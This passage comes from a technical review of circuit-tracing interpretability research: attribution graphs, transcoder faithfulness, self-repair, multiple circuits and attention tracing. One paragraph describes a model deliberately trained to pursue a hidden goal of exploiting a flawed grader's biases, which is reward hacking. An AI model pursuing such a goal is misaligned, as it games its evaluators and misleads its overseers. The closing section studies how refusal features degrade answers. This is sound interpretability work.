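The researchers could change the operation, the word and the language independently. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was prompted in. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for heat, also from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Exchanging the language features changed the language of the answer. For the synonym swap to work, the synonym features had to be about four times as active as on a normal synonym prompt.

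English still has a special role. The shared "say large" features often have stronger direct effects on the English words than on their translations, which rely more on language-specific features. The graphs don't fully show how "small" turns into "large", because the antonym features seem to do this partly by changing where attention heads attend, which the graphs leave out.

### Known names and false answers

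If a user asks Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replies that it can't find a record of him. The "can't answer" features behind this reply are on by default because features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant activate them directly. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones.

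To test this, Lindsey and colleagues switched on the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question didn't make the model decline to answer, although it should have under the simple version of the circuit. Many of the effects also needed activations far above normal, which suggests that the graph contains only part of the mechanism.

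This circuit may explain one kind of hallucination, a confident but false answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. When they asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said it couldn't confidently name a paper. Several "known answer" features were active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly than on the Jordan question, and they partly suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The circuit therefore seems to respond to whether the name is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the model knows a particular fact about the person. This evidence comes from one natural error, so other hallucinations may have different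 causes.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Haiku can represent possible rhymes for a couplet before it starts writing the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose a rhyme only at the end of that line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced back from "rabbit", they found important parts of the circuit on the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features there for "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn promoted the final word.

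Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a different line, ending in "habit". The researchers also tried steering the last word towards "green" from various positions, but it worked only at the line break. The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison, and suppressing them changed "like" to a word that led naturally to "habit".

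Features for planned words appeared in about half of the poems the researchers studied. In the other half, the CLT may have lacked the right features, or Haiku may not have planned. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted either "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position, and the line ended in that word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about boxes of books, Haiku wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". Haiku can evidently write towards a word that someone supplies, but the figure of about half is the only evidence of how often it chooses one itself.

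### Planning in smaller models

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in open models and set a stricter standard for it. By their definition, a model plans if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. It causes the model to produce that word or concept later than the next token (forward planning).
2. It causes the model to write a context in which that word or concept fits (backward planning).

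For example, a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it processes "The capital of Texas". This could satisfy the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would output "is" next whatever the capital was.

Researchers traced five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the main task, a prompt such as "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". All the models did well when the right article was "a", which is more common. The two smallest always chose "a", the middle two improved with size, and only the largest produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. On a similar task that involved counting, the smaller models worked out the number but still chose the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog".

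In the graphs, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made a correct "an" less likely and barely affected "a". Where a model had failed to produce "an", multiplying these features' activations by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features did not help. These mid-sized models therefore seem to have the mechanism, but far fewer of its features are active when they fail than when they succeed.

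Hanna and Ameisen also ruled out the simpler explanation that the "accountant" features raise the logit of "an" directly, because the effect became much weaker when they froze all the other features. A third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", was less successful.

When completing rhyming couplets, the largest Qwen model found a rhyme for about 60% of 985 first lines, but unlike Haiku, it typically began the second line with little planning. Towards the end of that line, features that represent being near the end of a line made attention heads attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyming sound.

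Steering the larger models towards a different sound at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which Hanna and Ameisen count as forward planning. This criterion is weak, because a feature that only records how the first line ended could meet it. To test for backward planning, they took the second lines a model had written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and steered the model towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often after either line, so the words written under steering had not made it more likely.

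The larger models showed signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, they had features for a specific upcoming word. Activating such features in ordinary stories sometimes made them write a whole phrase to fit that word, such as "in the night".

The contrast with Haiku could mean that longer plans require a more capable model, but the studies also differed in what they examined. Lindsey and colleagues looked closely at a striking plan in one poem and then checked a sample of others, while Hanna and Ameisen measured average effects over a large set of couplets. *What's the plan?* (2026) proposes a test that needs no transcoders, which could make such comparisons easier. The test adds a steering vector at a single token, such as the line break, and checks whether the rhyme changes several tokens later. The paper applies it to models from four families, with 1 to 32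 billion parameters.

### Models that read or generate images

Researchers have begun to use circuit tracing on models that handle images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* describes an experiment in which the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 received a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". Suppressing the middle-layer features for the appearance of Mars and activating those for Earth changed the model's answer to match Earth.

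When the model sees a picture of the sum 1 + 2, visual features for "3" appear in the middle layers, but it was unclear whether they help calculate the sum or only represent the result. The paper also suggests that the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand because general features for hands strongly promote "five" and overwhelm the features that could count.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Haiku because it comes from a single model, the researchers judged the results by inspection, and they made the changes in a version of the model whose MLP layers they had replaced with transcoders. A successful change therefore shows that the graph describes this modified version, and only indirectly that it describes Gemma.

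In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced circuits in FLUX.1, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The model applies the same network at every step, and the version they mainly used takes four steps. They built graphs for 20 image features at each step. On average, the text prompt's share of influence fell from 90% at the first step to 5% at the last, as the model came to rely on the partly finished image. They confirmed this shift by suppressing text features for a cat. Doing so during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of the images, but doing so during the last two never removed it.

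They also used graphs to correct errors. FLUX.1 tends to draw a white stop sign red, because features for the words "stop sign" activate the feature for red. Suppressing the red feature and three of its sources in the graph raised the share of images with the requested colour from 36% to 82% over eight prompts of this kind. Choosing the three extra features by how often they were active together with the red one gave 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, using the graph destroyed the object in fewer images, 14% compared with 22%. An annotator judged the images without knowing which method had produced them. Few language-model studies have compared a graph so directly with a simpler way of choosing features.

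### How far selection explains the successes

In most of the successful language cases, the prompt is short, the graph explains one output token, and the main path has only a few steps. Researchers can also easily see that 95 is right and that Texas is the natural step between Dallas and Austin, which helps them recognise the relevant features among hundreds of others. The method does worse when the crucial step is choosing where to attend, as in multiple-choice questions.

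Even in these cases, the diagram shows only the clearest part of the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths on almost every prompt. They also studied a model trained to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores from a flawed automatic grader, whose biases included favoring chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered chocolate. Features for the grader's biases contributed to this answer, and suppressing them changed it to vegetables. But the graph contained stronger paths to "chocolate" from ordinary recipe features unrelated to the grader. An explanation that mentioned only the hidden goal would have passed the intervention test but missed most of the influence on the answer.

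Selecting which cases to report does little to undermine an individual case if the researchers choose it before they know how the interventions will turn out. Lindsey and colleagues tried to do this. Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded. According to the joint review, other groups have reproduced many of the Haiku findings in small open models, although the behaviours there were often less "exciting".

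How researchers choose their cases matters much more for claims about what models usually do than for claims that a mechanism exists. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "undoubtedly a biased sample" and say the cases show only that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. Hanna and Ameisen instead fixed the tasks in advance and reported results over whole datasets. They found planning that worked for one pair of grammatical articles, worked less well for another and was largely absent in poetry.

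The success rate on ordinary text may be even lower than a quarter, because researchers tend to try prompts they expect to have an interesting mechanism. Tracing a large random sample of text would give a fairer figure, but labelling so many graphs by hand would take a lot of work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a method for labelling features automatically, which could make such a sample practical.

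## Testing a traced circuit against the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which matches the original model's output only because researchers correct its errors. To test whether the two models work the same way, researchers have to change something inside them and compare how they respond. For example, if the original model produces "DAG" the way the acronym graph shows, suppressing its "Digital" features should weaken the "say D_" features and lower the logit of "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues call this kind of agreement mechanistic faithfulness, and Barez and colleagues list "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

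### Constrained patching

A cross-layer feature is hard to suppress because it writes to many layers. Subtracting what it writes at each layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model, layer 3 produces its share of that output only in response to layer 2. Subtracting the feature's vector at layer 2 already changes layer 3's output, and subtracting at layer 3 changes it again.

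Constrained patching avoids this by fixing the MLP outputs in advance:

1. Run the prompt through the original model and record every MLP output and attention pattern.
2. Choose a range of layers, such as 1 to 5.
3. Calculate a new output for each MLP layer in the range by adding the vector that the feature writes there, multiplied by the change in the feature's activation.
4. Run the original model again with the MLP outputs in the range held at these new values and the attention patterns held at the recorded ones. The MLP layers after the range recompute as usual.
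5. Compare the later features and the logits with those from the first run.

A short range leaves out much of what the feature writes, while a long one freezes layers whose response the researcher wants to see. In the 18-layer research model, the "Analytics" features act mainly through "say" features in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off as the range approached layer 13 and to shrink after that, because the frozen layers could no longer respond. Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range, so it includes their responses, but errors accumulate each time the transcoder encodes and decodes the vectors.

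Ameisen and colleagues usually set features to the negative of their normal activations instead of to zero, because the features may capture only part of a mechanism. Suppose a signal has a strength of 4 in the model and the features account for 2 of it. Setting the features to zero leaves a signal of 2, whereas setting them to −2 cancels it. This may put the model in a state that no real text would produce, so the result is weaker evidence of what the features do at normal strength. Some groups of features needed stronger steering. Setting the "say _A" group to −1 times its normal value had only a minor effect on the logit, but −5 times had a clear effect.

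A successful test can also be weak evidence for a circuit. When attention is frozen, the direct effect of feature A on feature B is a fixed linear calculation, so an experiment is almost certain to confirm it. Confirmation is guaranteed if the intervention's layer range ends at the layer where B reads. Testing indirect effects is more informative. If A activates B, B activates C, and C raises a token's logit, the experiment can test whether suppressing A also weakens C and lowers the logit. On the acronym prompt, suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features, as expected from the graph.

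Still, Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse. They typically changed whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effects, and chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect. Mazur and colleagues used stricter controls in their work on image generation. In ten of the experiments, blinded annotators chose from a list of answers fixed in advance. Five experiments had three annotators each, and their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.71–0.80. Mazur and colleagues replaced only the MLP layers containing an altered feature with transcoders and left the rest of the original network in place.

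### Errors that grow with depth

Besides testing individual graphs, Ameisen and colleagues measured how well graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. They then compared these changes with each feature's influence on the later ones according to the graph, including indirect paths. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. It would be 1 if features with more influence in the graph always had larger effects in the model, and 0 if the two rankings were unrelated. Few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse.

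This is good evidence that the graph identifies the important connections, but weak evidence about the size of their effects. The test also doesn't distinguish positive effects from negative ones, because influence has no sign and the researchers took absolute values of the measured effects. Each ablation covered only the feature's own layer and the next two.

Another experiment tested the whole local replacement model. The researchers applied the same disturbance to the substitute and to the original, both with frozen attention patterns. In each model, they subtracted the undisturbed internal vector from the disturbed one, which gives the change that the disturbance caused. If u is the change in the substitute and v the change in the original, they calculated

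cosine similarity = u·v ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

normalised error = ‖u − v‖² ÷ ‖v‖²

One layer after the disturbance, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised error about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 means the two changes point about 37 degrees apart. If they had the same length, the normalised error would be 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The difference in direction alone could therefore account for an error of this size.

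The substitute's errors compound over further layers. It gradually becomes less accurate about the direction of the change, and it can get the size badly wrong, especially with larger CLTs. One cause is that its error terms stay fixed. Suppose an MLP output is 1.0, with 0.8 from the transcoder and 0.2 from the error term. If a disturbance removes whatever triggered this output, the original model loses the full 1.0 but the substitute loses only 0.8. The substitute's next layer then starts from a residual stream that is off by 0.2 and adds its own error. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation explains much of the error in size, since the substitute can't rescale the vectors when they grow or shrink.

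These errors limit how far through the network a researcher can trust a graph. A claim that one feature activates another two layers later requires only a few layers of the substitute to respond like the original. For a claim that a feature in layer 2 determines the answer through a chain ending in layer 16, every layer in between has to respond correctly, and the graph's predictions are much worse at that distance. The late part of a long chain therefore needs a separate intervention on a feature near its end. Per-layer transcoders don't avoid the problem. Their cosine similarities were broadly the same, and their normalised error was lower after one layer but grew slightly faster after that.

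The case studies still usually matched what the graphs suggested. But strongly suppressing a whole group and finding that the expected token becomes less likely is a much easier test than predicting the full change in a vector with thousands of entries.

### Right outputs from the wrong steps

A transcoder could reproduce an MLP layer perfectly on its training data but use a different method, and so give different results on other inputs. This may have happened in the Copenhagen example, where per-layer transcoders show the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other but the CLT does not. Suppressing the Denmark features halfway through the original model would help test which account is right. If the reinforcement is real, the model's later Copenhagen features should weaken. The CLT graph gives no reason to expect that, because it has no connections from Denmark back to Copenhagen.

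The training objective may make such shortcuts common. The sparsity penalty depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a combined length of 3, so at the same activation its penalty is at most a third of what nine separate features would incur. An early feature that skips the intermediate steps can therefore incur a smaller penalty than a faithful chain of features.

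Suppose a model computes in one layer whether inputs a and b differ and whether c and d differ, then computes in the next whether both are true. If each input has two possible values, only four of the 16 combinations give the answer yes. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could have an early feature for each of these four that writes the answer directly to the later layer, and the graph would then show one step instead of two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates such shortcuts in a toy model whose workings were known. It also presents preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different accounts of the same behaviour in real language models. The shorter paths that make CLT graphs easier to read may therefore be partly a product of how CLTs are trained.

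Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too, as Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed with a very simple function. The model to be explained takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Two units per number are enough to do this:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so one unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. A transcoder trained on random inputs easily learned this solution.

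Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the transcoder's training data. When p made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised p and produced the whole answer for it. The features that would normally have handled those three numbers shifted so that they no longer activated on p. The model treats p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the model hadn't. It did so because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. Memorisation depended on how often p was repeated and how strong the penalty was.

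On p, the output is correct, so comparing outputs there would not reveal the problem, but a small change to the input would. Suppose the memorising feature has the activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds it to each of the first three outputs. On p, the activation is 1, and so are the three outputs. If the first number drops to 0.5, the activation also drops to 0.5, and if no other feature responds, the outputs are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The correct answer is (0.5, 1, 1). A graph of the transcoder would show the second output depending on the first input, although it does not in the model.

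Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match these dependences as well as the outputs. A layer's Jacobian, J, records them. An additional penalty,

‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

averaged over random directions v, makes it costly for the transcoder's Jacobian to differ from the model's. In the toy model, this eliminated the memorising feature, though some of the ordinary features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as very preliminary and doubts that an exact match would be desirable in a language model, since superposition probably adds small, irrelevant dependences to the true Jacobian. Still, the example shows that good reconstruction and interpretable features don't guarantee the right mechanism. A real transcoder's training text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, so the conditions for this kind of memorisation are not exotic.

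Circuits found without transcoders can also misrepresent the model. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results on small transformers trained with few connections, and presents evidence that the circuits pruned from them don't match what the models compute. Pruning searches for a small set of parts that can do the task, which may not be the set the model normally uses.

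### Several circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests can single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check every candidate. In one network trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the output perfectly. Each circuit had on average about 536 valid interpretations, or ways to assign logical steps to its parts, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

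One difficulty is that the tests are too lenient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a model that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Keeping only A, only B, or both reproduces every output. Preferring the smallest circuit makes this worse, because it rules out the correct description, which includes both nodes, and leaves A and B tied.

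Interventions on single nodes can distinguish between these circuits. When X is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0, the model still outputs 1 because of B, but a circuit containing only A outputs 0. A circuit containing only B fails in the same way when the researcher sets B to 0. Only the circuit with both nodes always responds like the model. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from judging a circuit by its outputs alone, and disappears when the circuit must also match the model's responses to interventions.

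Language models are far too large for anyone to list every circuit, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for different circuits that do the same task. They trained an adjustable switch for each connection, found one circuit that did the task with everything else set to zero, and then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the same connections. For the Mary-and-John task, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each of which preferred the right name every time. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. Random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmark tasks and variants, the overlap between two circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%.

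Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task exist side by side and are active in normal use, but their own results leave room for doubt. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If the second circuit could do the task independently, the model should have been able to use it, unless the 96 edges it shares with the first are indispensable. The second circuit may work only when the rest of the model is switched off.

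Repeating the search 20 times produced circuits with only 11 edges in common. A circuit made of just those edges still chose the right name more than 90% of the time, so the small overlap is weak evidence against a common core. The researchers then reduced this circuit to three edges, which chose the right name 86.7% of the time. These edges run from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, on to one attention head in a late layer, and from there to the output.

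That head is one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit, so in the full model it lowers the right answer's logit. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it probably spreads its attention evenly and lowers each name's logit in proportion to how often the name occurs. "John" occurs twice, so "Mary" ends up with the higher logit. If this reading is right, the three edges solve the task by a method that the full model doesn't rely on, and an optimiser with some 32,000 switches can assemble a working circuit from a model's parts without finding the mechanism the model uses.

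Findings differ on how similar the alternative circuits are. Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges shared a core and worked on one another's inputs, which suggests a single mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The two results are compatible because Makou and colleagues varied the input data and kept the task fixed, whereas *Explanation Multiplicity* varies seven choices in the analysis. Since the type of ablation partly defines what a circuit has to do, circuits found under different choices might well do different things. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looks for alternatives among the neurons of real models and finds them often for uncertain answers and less often for confident ones.

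Méloux and colleagues also consider whether uniqueness matters. For someone who only wants to change an output, any circuit that correctly predicts the effects of interventions may be good enough. Uniqueness matters more for claims about what the model does, such as whether it worked out an answer or recalled it. Two circuits can give the same results on every test so far and still support different claims, and they may give different predictions for untested inputs.

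### Self-repair

The model with two copies of its input also shows why ablation can miss an important component. With A removed, B still supplies the answer, and with B removed, A does. A researcher who ablates one node at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both destroys the behaviour. The same pattern of results can arise in another way, if B is normally inactive and starts working only when A fails. The table shows what each path supplies when X is 1:

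| Ablated | Two redundant paths | One path with a backup | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 1, B: 0 | Right |
| A | A: 0, B: 1 | A: 0, B: 1 | Right |
| B | A: 1, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 0 | Right |
| Both | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 | Wrong |

The answers are identical in both cases, so a researcher has to measure B's contribution before and after ablating A. If it rises, this is self-repair, but if B was already contributing and its contribution stays the same, the model was redundant.

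Wang and colleagues found self-repair in GPT-2 small when they ablated all three name-mover heads, which had seemed essential for copying "Mary" to the output. The logit difference fell by only about 5%, because eight backup name movers, which contribute little in ordinary runs, took over the copying. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a more general version, which they named the Hydra effect. When they removed an important attention head or layer, another component compensated. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from having several routes that are all active from the start.

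Normalisation causes some repair by itself, without any backup component. Suppose the residual vector at the last position has a length of 10. One head contributes 1 unit in the direction of the right answer, and all the other components together contribute 2. Normalisation divides by the length, so the answer's score is (1 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.30. Removing the head leaves 2 units, but if the head also wrote a lot in other directions, the vector's length might fall to 8. The score is then 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, whereas subtracting the head's share from the original score would give 0.20. The drop is half as large as expected, although no other component changed what it wrote.

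Later work suggests that overlapping functions are a normal result of training. Makou and colleagues cite a finding that several circuits in Llama-2 7B write the answer token at the same time during step-by-step reasoning. They also cite a 2026 theoretical result about models trained on hierarchically structured data. Under its assumptions, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, favours symmetric solutions that spread predictive power over several components, so the others can always compensate if one is lost. Layers also correct one another in undisturbed runs, so what looks like a purpose-built backup may be an ordinary correction that was not needed until the ablation.

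Self-repair can make predictions from attribution graphs wrong. Ameisen and colleagues note that initially inactive components could dampen the effect of a disturbance. The graph contains only active features, so a backup that is inactive on the prompt doesn't appear in it. Someone may therefore predict from the graph that suppressing a group of features will change the answer, then see no change, even if every edge is correct.

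### When an ablation changes nothing

If ablating a component leaves the answer unchanged, the model can give that answer on the tested prompts without the component. The component may still contribute when it is present, because later components can compensate for its removal. To check, a researcher can hold all later components at their normal values, which prevents compensation, and measure the component's direct effect. Suppose a head normally adds 2 to the right answer's logit, and later components add an extra 1.9 when the head is missing. An ordinary ablation lowers the logit by only 0.1, while the direct measurement gives the full 2.

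Patching in both directions also helps to distinguish a redundant component from an unimportant one, since restoring either of two redundant paths brings the answer back. When two components are both necessary, corrupting either one destroys the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

A model that survives one removal may not survive the next. In the model with paths A and B, ablating A leaves the answer unchanged but removes the only backup for B, so a disturbance to B that was previously harmless now makes the model fail. Chen and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they cut the edges of the three-edge circuit in the full model. Cutting any one edge left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%, so the model preferred the wrong name most of the time. The size of the drop is puzzling because the three edges form a single chain, so a second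 cut should add little to the first. The result needs an independent check before anyone builds on it.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and its edges form more than 500 million pairs. Researchers have to choose which combinations to try. For example, they can look for components that become more active after the first ablation, or simultaneously remove all components that seem to have the same function. Failing to find a combination that breaks the behaviour is weak evidence that none exists.

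An ablation damages a model differently from a difficult prompt. Suppose either of two attention heads can produce a behaviour, but both depend on the same earlier feature. Removing one head leaves the behaviour intact, while a misspelt name that keeps the earlier feature from activating can disable both. Researchers therefore have to vary the prompt as well as the model's internals to find such failures.

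## Attention and links between distant tokens

Every link between two token positions depends on where some attention head attends. A standard attribution graph takes these attention patterns as given and doesn't explain why the heads attend where they do. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this omission made their graphs essentially useless.

### What a graph with frozen attention omits

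Induction, the continuation of an earlier sequence, is the simplest example. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs, the mechanism has three steps:

1. In layer 1, a previous-token head at "Sally" attends to the "Aunt" before it and adds the information "the previous token was Aunt" to the residual stream at "Sally".
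2. In layer 2, an induction head at the final "Aunt" compares the current token with that information at each earlier position. "Sally" gets a high score because it came after "Aunt".
3. The head's OV half copies "Sally" to the final position and raises its logit.

A graph built with frozen attention shows only the third step. Haiku's graph has strong edges from the "Sally" token to "say Sally" features and to the logit. These edges show that the model copied "Sally", but not why a head attended to that token. In the two-layer circuit, the first "Aunt" matters only because it raises an attention score, so the graph would show no path from it to the answer, even though the mechanism can't work without it.

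One can guess the missing steps in induction, but those in answering a multiple-choice question are harder to guess. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B and to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but a model that always picked the second option could produce much the same graph. The researchers searched manually and found three features that activate on the correct option, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They could only guess how the features directed attention to the right letter.

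Circuits made of whole components can lose links between positions for a different reason. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that most automated methods give a head one importance score for the entire prompt, even if the head matters at only one token. It extends edge attribution patching to score positions separately. Because prompts differ in length, it also labels spans that have the same role in each prompt, so that their scores can be averaged across prompts.

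### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing part to attribution graphs. An attention score is a product of two residual vectors, one at the query position, which attends, and one at the key position, which it may attend to. If SAEs express both vectors as sums of features, the product expands into one term for each pair:

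score = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ cₙ (dₘᵀ W_QK dₙ) + bias and error terms

Here aₘ and cₙ are the activations of feature m at the query position and feature n at the key position, and dₘ and dₙ are the features' vectors. Suppose a "multiple-choice answer needed" feature has an activation of 3 at the end of the prompt, a "correct answer" feature has an activation of 2 on "1945", and the term in brackets is 0.4. This pair adds 3 × 2 × 0.4 = 2.4 to the score. Softmax turns differences in score into ratios of attention, so if nothing else distinguishes "1945" from "1865", the head attends about 11 times as strongly to "1945" (e^2.4 ≈ 11).

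If "1865" also gained 2.4, the advantage would disappear. The attention pattern depends on how the scores at different positions compare, but the method breaks down the score at only one position at a time. A researcher can inspect the other positions too, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

The researcher also needs to know which heads carried each edge of the graph. Between features several layers apart, information can pass through a different combination of heads at each layer. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping attention, five layers allow 13⁵, or about 370,000, combinations. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using SAE features at every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer. The contribution of head h to the edge from feature s to feature t is then

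aₛ aₜ (dₜᵀ W_OV dₛ) · Aₕ

where Aₕ is the attention weight between the two positions. These values, called head loadings, show which heads' scores are worth expanding.

The drawback is that the steps through MLP layers, which are linear with transcoders, become nonlinear, so the edges may hold only for the prompt being traced. Kamath and colleagues also tried replacing attention layers with multitoken transcoders. As Anthropic describes them, each feature has its own mixture of the existing heads' attention patterns. With these transcoders, errors built up across the layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

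### What the feature pairs revealed

In Haiku, the heads that retrieve "Sally" respond to the word before it, but their attention scores also reflect a general tendency to attend to names and a match between features for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally" only where the chosen heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for an aunt. The suppression had to cover roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to have this effect. When they froze the attention of all the others, fewer than half as many heads were enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

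The previous-token step also depends on meaning. The heads that carry "Aunt" to "Sally" match a feature for first names with one for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". This can't be the whole explanation, because a text with several titles would contain several matches. Many models adjust their attention scores for the distance between tokens, and the analysis did not include this effect.

The method also filled a gap in the earlier graph for the opposite of "petit", the French word for "small". A limited set of attention heads carries the edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, and features for opposites at the query position help direct those heads. Suppressing the features for opposites made Haiku predict French synonyms of "petit" instead of "grand".

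For the question about the war, the expansion confirmed that "correct answer" features attract the heads that choose the letter. Features indicating that a multiple-choice answer is due strengthen this effect. Moving the "correct answer" features from option B to A or C changed Haiku's answer to match. The researchers could trace these features partly to "1945" and to the mention of the war's end, but error nodes hid the links between the two. The method shows how Haiku finds the option marked as correct, but only part of how it marks 1945 as correct.

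Sometimes the main information is which attention head links two tokens. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that "concordance" heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance" heads do so when they don't. They had expected Haiku to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Similar "banana" features feed both kinds of head, so a graph that adds up the contributions of all heads doesn't show which kind was involved.

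Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the attention heads' query inputs changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Changing it from "No" to "Yes" took stronger steering. The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, apparently by using features for numbers five apart, without first working out the sum. Kamath and colleagues don't know how many kinds of fact these heads can check.

### When a refusal feature disrupts the answer

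Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) include a preliminary study that uses the same method to explain wrong answers. The researchers wrote 129 two-option questions, and Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they preceded each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

"Correct answer" features were still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, so Haiku usually still represented which option was right. But the heads that normally attend to that option now often attended more to the wrong one, so the error arose before the final layers rather than through a last-moment switch.

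The researchers traced the change to a "refuse and redirect" feature. In ordinary text, it activates where the model detects harm and offers an alternative. At the query position, it interacts with harm-detection features at the key positions to lower the attention score. In a typical answer-selecting head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" features.

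Steering this one feature negatively restored accuracy to 93%. Steering it only in the query inputs of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention.

The harm-detection half of the explanation is weaker. If harm features on the right option reduce attention to it, suppressing them there should restore the answer, but it did not consistently do so. Strengthening them on the wrong option, however, raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers. They also found interactions with error terms that they could not interpret.

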